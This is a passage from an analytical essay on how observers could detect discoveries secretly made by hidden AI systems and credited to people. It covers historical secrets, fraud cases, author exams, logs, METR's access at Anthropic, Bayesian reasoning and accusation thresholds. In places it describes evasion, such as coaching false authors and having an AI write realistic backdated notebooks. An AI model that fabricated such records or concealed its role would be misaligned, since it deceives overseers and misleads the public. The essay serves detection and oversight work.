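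An outsider can't detect an unused secret from its results, and Ultra shows that even heavy use may not expose one. The British used it for years against an enemy who was actively looking for a leak. They could choose which results the Germans saw and supply a cover explanation for them. IBM couldn't do that with DES, because everyone who used the cipher needed the complete tables.

Having something to compare an artefact with mattered more than having the artefact. The DES tables were public from the beginning, and a group at Stanford had worked out several of the design rules by 1976. But no outsider could explain their purpose until Biham and Shamir found the attack that the rules were meant to stop. Stevens needed only weeks for his analysis because cryptographers had spent eight years publishing attacks on MD5.

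An observer of AI discoveries is closer to the position of the DES critics, since the hidden system's methods are unknown. But the DES case suggests that old results are worth re-examining when public knowledge improves. Suppose a company patents a drug in 2026, and in 2030 biologists discover an unexpected way that similar drugs damage the liver. If the 2026 drug and several of the company's other drugs were all built to avoid that damage, the company probably knew about it four years early. The patent dates would prove that it hadn't learned from the biologists. They wouldn't show whether an AI or a very good toxicologist had made the discovery. Re-examining old results would also fail for a result like the Jacobian counterexample, which has no design choices to explain.

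Wishful thinking can lead to a missed secret or a false accusation. Maertens had reason to want Enigma to be secure, and RSA's supporters had a commercial reason to want a rival method to be unsafe. Bernstein had designed a competitor to the NIST curves, as Valsorda mentions, though that doesn't make his technical argument wrong. Flyorov wanted uranium research to restart, and he was right. A motive is therefore a reason to check an argument more carefully, but not to reject it.

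### Secrets missing from the list

We can't estimate from these six cases how often outsiders discover secret knowledge, because we know only about secrets that somebody eventually exposed. Suppose 100 organisations each hide a discovery. Outsiders find 10 of the discoveries, the owners later reveal another 5, and the other 85 stay secret. A historian would know of 15 cases and conclude that outsiders had found two-thirds of the hidden discoveries, although the true share is one in ten.

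The delays in the table have the same bias. They range from weeks to decades, but they exclude any secret that is still kept, even after 60 years. New Scientist's estimate for P versus NP had the same flaw. Secrets like GCHQ's are probably the most underrepresented, because they leave nothing for outsiders to find and their owners can stay silent.

Some false alarms are also missing from the record, because the suspicions can never be cleared up. The researchers could trace the elliptic-curve seeds only because they came from a simple generator started from a clock, which left few enough possibilities for a computer to search. If the NSA had used a good physical source of randomness, as careful cryptographers normally would, there would have been no pattern to find, and people would still suspect seeds that had been chosen just as innocently.

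## Ruling out other explanations

People could suspect the NIST curves for so long partly because nobody had a way to test the innocent explanation. An observer who has found an abnormal rate or style of discovery should therefore list the explanations that don't involve a hidden capability and work out what each one predicts. There are six main ones:

1. Luck, which will give a few laboratories a remarkable year if the observer watches hundreds of them.
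2. A new instrument or idea that lets its first users solve problems that had defeated everyone else.
3. An exceptional person.
4. Undisclosed use of public AI.
5. Bought or stolen work, such as a theorem from a paper mill or an idea from a manuscript that the author refereed.
6. Fraud, meaning that the results are false.

Some of these explanations become easy to recognise over time. A laboratory that was only lucky goes back to its usual rate of discovery. If a laboratory owes its success to a new microscope, other laboratories speed up once they buy one. An exceptional researcher usually stays exceptional after changing employers, whereas one who relied on a company's secret AI system would lose access to it. A decline after a move could have other causes, though, because people who move also lose good colleagues and equipment.

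Exceptional people are rare, but they exist. In 1905 Albert Einstein, a 26-year-old patent clerk with no university post, published papers that changed the physics of light, atoms, and space and time. A test for an unusual rate or range of discoveries would have flagged him on both counts.

### Two cases of doubtful data

Fraud can produce nearly every warning sign that a hidden capability would. Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist, joined the American industrial laboratory Bell Labs in the late 1990s. He reported turning organic materials into lasers, superconductors and single-molecule transistors. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days (Garisto, *September 2002*, 2022).

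Schön seemed to have a new technique, a special instrument and unusual talent, all respectable explanations for his success. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the physicist Arthur Ramirez pointed out that Bell Labs had spent several years assembling the necessary expertise, and that one of Schön's colleagues had been working on very pure crystals since 1997. Schön also used a machine at his old university in Konstanz to add insulating layers that nobody else could match.

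Other groups tried and failed to repeat Schon's results, but their failures were not conclusive. *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* (Goodstein, 2002) explains that experiments in this field depend on the skill and luck of whoever prepares the sample, so a failure with one sample proves nothing.

The published graphs provided better evidence. Researchers at Bell Labs noticed that two of Schön's papers, about different materials, contained curves with the same random noise. If each wiggle in the noise could only go up or down, two curves would match on 20 wiggles by chance about once in a million (2²⁰) times. Schön replied that he had mixed up two figures, and he published a correction. Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found part of the same pattern in a third paper. With Lydia Sohn of Princeton, he found two more sets of matching curves. Six papers soon came under suspicion, and Schön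 was the only person named on all of them.

Bell Labs appointed a committee in May 2002 to investigate Schön's work. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, 2002). Schön had made the devices and measurements almost entirely alone, and no colleague had witnessed the most important results. He had not kept proper records, he had deleted nearly all his raw data, and no working device survived. But electronic drafts of his papers still contained the numbers behind the graphs. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes two curves that were supposedly measured under different conditions. When the committee divided one curve by 3.96, it matched the other at every point but one. In another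 manuscript, Schön reported a precision that would have required 5,000 measurements.

If today's AI had existed in 2001, an observer might easily have taken Schön for the public face of a secret system. He published quickly, across a wide range of topics, and left no trail showing how he made his discoveries. But a hidden capability is only valuable if its discoveries work, and other labs could not reproduce his.

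The second case is a study of 1,018 researchers at an unnamed American company, posted in November 2024 by a doctoral student in economics at MIT. The student claimed that researchers with access to an AI tool had discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and developed 17 per cent more prototypes. Two eminent MIT economists praised the work. According to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science brought them concerns in January 2025, and they took these to the university. MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. It kept the outcome of its investigation confidential, so the public has no official finding on whether the student invented the data.

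In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blogger trained in materials science concluded that the data were probably fabricated and listed warning signs in the paper. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, which is unusual in a trial of something so complicated. Only a handful of companies employ as many materials researchers as the study describes, and none quite fits its mix of specialities. The student had also apparently done difficult crystal-structure calculations, included in an appendix, without any background in the subject. That last sign alone would fit undisclosed chatbot use just as well as fraud.

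An observer can rule out fraud in a result by confirming it with a proof checker for a theorem or an independently made sample for a material. Goodstein's theory of misconduct suggests where to be most careful. In the cases he had studied, the scientists were under career pressure, thought they already knew the right answer and worked in fields where experiments are hard to repeat exactly. The third condition applies to much of biology and materials science but not to mathematics.

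### Giving the problem to public models

Once somebody has confirmed a result, the easiest check is to give the same problem to public models from the time when the authors did the work. If a model solves it, undisclosed use of public AI is enough to explain the result without a hidden capability, though this doesn't prove that the authors used the model.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a similar test for judging mathematicians. Guo would subtract whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and would do this for every paper instead of relying on AI detectors. An observer can do the same to find which part of a discovery still needs explaining.

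Researchers who use public AI tools may contribute little of the science themselves. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic, scientific papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months. Some of the results came from a model that had been public for almost two months. A small theoretical group could therefore multiply its output without access to anything secret.

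If the public models fail, the observer may not have tried hard enough. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 130 billion tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for that run. Anthropic's model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens to improve the bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis. At ten million dollars for 130 billion tokens, 31 million tokens would cost about $2,400, which an observer might spend on one suspicious paper but not on each of a thousand.

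The authors may also have had information that the observer lacks. In the 3SUM test, the same public models failed without a student's unpublished notes and succeeded with them. A researcher with a public chatbot and private notes could therefore produce a result that no outsider can reproduce.

The observer should run the test soon after the result appears and keep the outputs. Gusev and Bernal Neira stress that a measured limitation is evidence only about one model on one date. A newer model might succeed only because it is better or has seen the published solution, and companies withdraw old models.

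Even if a thorough test fails to reproduce the result with public AI, that only makes public AI a less likely explanation. An exceptional mathematician, a new idea or a stolen proof could still explain the result.

### Questioning the authors

The next check is to ask the named authors to explain their work. An examiner can ask unexpected questions, which are harder to prepare for than the recorded talk that STOC requires.

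Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, built a prototype of such an exam. Authors submit a paper and describe what they contributed. A language model then writes questions for them and marks the answers. It asks four kinds of question:

- Which of several versions of a detailed claim matches the paper?
- Why did the authors make a choice that the paper doesn't justify?
- What does a concept that the paper takes for granted mean, and why does it matter here?
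- Under what realistic condition would the method or the main finding break down?

The team tried it on 31 researchers, mostly doctoral students. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers and 15 minutes to answer eight about an unfamiliar paper, which the team had emailed them the day before. The researchers scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper will be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.90). Leaving out the multiple-choice questions, which people could answer by searching the text, raises the figure to 93 per cent.

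The exam is good at exposing authors who have barely read their papers, such as careless paper mill customers or people who submitted a chatbot's output unread. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand but scored only 1.3.

The test can also fail genuine authors and pass impostors. Payan and colleagues put its best false-positive rate at around 20 per cent, which means that about one in five genuine authors would look like impostors. Three participants did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. One of them, who scored 22.9 on their own paper, objected that the marking scheme had rejected their account of something they had invented. Some participants couldn't answer questions about parts of the work that a co-author had done. Conversely, a participant who recognised the unfamiliar paper as close to their own research scored almost as well on it after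 five minutes of preparation (50.6) as on their own paper (53.1).

Payan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people questioned about an unfamiliar paper in their field and those questioned about one outside it. They take this as a sign that the exam measures more than knowledge of the field. But each group had only about 15 people, and the observed difference favoured those who knew the field.

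The participants also had a day to prepare, didn't know exactly what the test was for and had nothing to lose. A company that released an AI's discovery under a chemist's name could give the chemist months to study it and rehearse the answers. Payan and colleagues say that the exam measures whether authors have the knowledge to check the work, not whether they did it. The two experts who wrote up Claude's 3SUM algorithm, for example, would surely have passed.

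A failed exam is weaker evidence of false authorship if false authors have been coached for it. Suppose 90 per cent of uncoached false authors fail, compared with 20 per cent of genuine authors. The likelihood ratio is 4.5. If coaching cuts the failure rate among false authors to 30 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5.

A human interviewer can also ask about things that aren't in the paper, such as what the authors tried first and why it didn't work. Coached authors would need an invented history, and their accounts would have to match if they were interviewed separately. Small disagreements are only weak evidence of coaching, since honest people also misremember, as Solinas did with the elliptic-curve seeds.

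### Asking for drafts, notebooks and logs

The observer can next ask for dated records and compare them with the authors' answers. Records of three years of failed attempts, stored on a university's server, would be strong evidence of human work. Records can also help identify stolen work, because the victim's should be older than the thief's.

Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, propose a standard package for recording how researchers used AI. It would contain the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts and outputs, and the changes people made afterwards. As a demonstration, the team packaged the records of a small language model that had helped with a literature review.

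If a log is confidential, the authors can publish a hash of it instead. If they later show the log to an investigator, the investigator can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the log since the hash was published.

A published hash shows that a log is unaltered, but not that it is complete. An author could publish the hash of a session in which a chatbot corrected grammar, and leave out the session that produced the proof. Such records mostly help honest people prove what they did. A dishonest organisation could also have its AI write a realistic notebook, complete with mistakes, and backdate the files on its own computers. Copies that a journal, an email provider or an outside laboratory has held since the work was done are much harder to fake.

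Missing records are weaker evidence than they seem, because most researchers with messy notebooks are just untidy. Bell Labs managers heard about problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 and wrongly put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. After the scandal, Bell Labs required its scientists to archive their computer files and to strike out changes in them.

### Comparing resources with output

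An organisation's staff, equipment and spending limit what people there could have done unaided. Schön made devices, measured them, processed the data and wrote most of the papers, partly using a machine on another continent. With a paper appearing every eight days, he had little time for any of this. The blogger worked in the other direction, trying to identify the company in the MIT paper, but no likely company seemed to have enough researchers of the right kinds for the study.

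This check can support an ordinary explanation. If a laboratory bought a new instrument or hired twenty people shortly before its results improved, the observer should consider those changes first. If its resources are too small to explain the results, that suggests it used some kind of AI, but doesn't show whether the AI was public or secret. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced work faster than two people could read it, and anyone can rent such agents.

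Invoices could help to separate the two. A group that used billions of tokens from a public provider would normally have a record of paying for them or receiving them free. If the group clearly did work on that scale and nobody can find an account with a provider, somebody else may have supplied the computing power. The method fails for cheaper discoveries, because a bill of $2,400 is easy to miss in a research budget or on a private credit card. A private company also has no duty to show its accounts to outsiders, though a funder, an investor or a court may be able to demand them.

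### Assessors inside the company

All these checks are easier for someone who can see a company's internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving METR staff access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

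METR published its first results three weeks after the announcement, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times.

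Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

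The House of Commons business committee asked for the full text, and Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than 2, but the assessors found details in the private version that no outsider could have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks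 from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in September that METR could not be a real check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies (as METR acknowledges), and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding partly answers the worry about social ties, but not the worries about staffing and access.

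METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research, not who gets the credit for discoveries. But assessors with similar access could check for false attribution by searching an unreleased model's logs for a theorem or a molecule and comparing the dates with those of the paper or patent. If the model produced the result first and the named authors had access to its output, that would rule out most of the other explanations. The authors could still have made the discovery independently, as happened with RSA.

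This check fails if the company hides a project from the assessors or never lets any assessors in. Redaction could also remove the relevant finding. Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding information include commercial sensitivity, and a company that had secretly designed a valuable drug with AI could give the same reason for withholding the logs that proved it.

### A worked example

An observer can combine these checks with Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form multiplies the odds of an explanation by the likelihood ratio of each new finding. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

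Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, the observer thinks one group in 1,000 is releasing discoveries from a hidden capability, so the odds for any given group are 1 to 999. One group's results then show a pattern that is 25 times as likely with a hidden capability as without one. Public models also fail to reproduce the results, which is 10 times as likely with a hidden capability, and the authors can't explain their work, which is 5 times as likely.

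| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of a hidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Abnormal pattern | 25 | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| Public models fail | 10 | 250 to 999 | 20% |
| Authors can't explain the work | 5 | 1,250 to 999 | 56% |

With the abnormal pattern alone, a hidden capability is still very unlikely, because groups without one are far more common. All three findings together raise the probability to only 56 per cent. The remaining 44 per cent includes honest discovery, bought work and undisclosed AI use. If the observer had initially assumed that one group in 10,000 had a hidden capability, the same evidence would have raised the probability to 11 per cent.

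The ratio of 10 for the failure of public models is generous, because it requires public models to reproduce at least nine in ten of the results that have other explanations. If they would fail on 60 per cent of those results, the ratio could be at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, which would make the final probability 17 per cent.

The calculation also treats the last two findings as independent. The ratio of 5 would follow if, overall, 50 per cent of authors fronting for a hidden capability can't explain their work, compared with 10 per cent of other authors. But public models tend to fail on difficult results, which are also harder for anyone to explain. If 25 per cent of the other authors can't explain the results on which public models fail, the ratio drops to 2 and the final probability to 33 per cent. If the authors' failure to explain their work adds no new evidence, the probability stays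 at 20 per cent.

Dependence between the findings can also strengthen the case. Many people who can't explain their papers got them from a public chatbot, and the failure of public models makes that explanation less likely. If only 5 per cent of the other authors still can't explain their work once such cases are excluded, the ratio rises to 10 and the probability to 71 per cent. The observer therefore has to estimate each ratio given the earlier findings. Here the probability could be anywhere from 20 to 71 per cent, so the single figure of 56 per cent is much less precise than it looks.

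### When to accuse

Whether 56 per cent is enough to act on depends on the harm of each possible mistake. Call the harm of wrongly accusing somebody *F* and the harm of missing a real case *M*. Accusing does less harm on average when the probability of a hidden capability is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false public accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed case, the observer should not accuse anyone when the probability of being right is below 90 per cent. At 56 per cent, 44 of every 100 accusations would be false.

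A false accusation can ruin a career, and a later correction rarely gets the same attention. The accusation could also make other researchers more cautious. Goodstein warned that science depends on people being free to be wrong, and that enormous damage would follow if they feared that others would treat an error as misconduct. Even taking the test can do harm. One greCAPTCHA participant began to wonder whether they misunderstood their field after a low score on an unfamiliar paper close to their own research. In a case of false attribution, the people named on the paper may be victims themselves, like the engineers in Tegmark's story.

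Missing a real case also does harm. An organisation could obtain patents it has no right to, and honest researchers could lose jobs and grants to people who secretly use AI. Governments would underestimate how far AI had advanced. The observer may be able to recognise the case later, when public knowledge improves, as it did with DES, but by then the organisation may have used its lead for years.

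A confidential inquiry does much less harm to an innocent person, so it can be justified at a lower probability. If that harm is a twentieth of the harm of missing a real case, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5 per cent. In the worked example, the observer would keep watching at 2.4 per cent and ask for an inquiry after the public models failed. Bell Labs could have asked Schön for his notebooks when the first warnings arrived in the autumn of 2001. It waited until May 2002, while other laboratories kept trying to repeat his experiments.

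An inquiry that ends in a finding should normally publish its reasons. Bell Labs released its committee's report, which cleared all of Schön's co-authors of misconduct and set out the evidence against him. MIT's confidentiality protects the student's privacy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the university's conclusion or learning from the investigation how to recognise similar cases.
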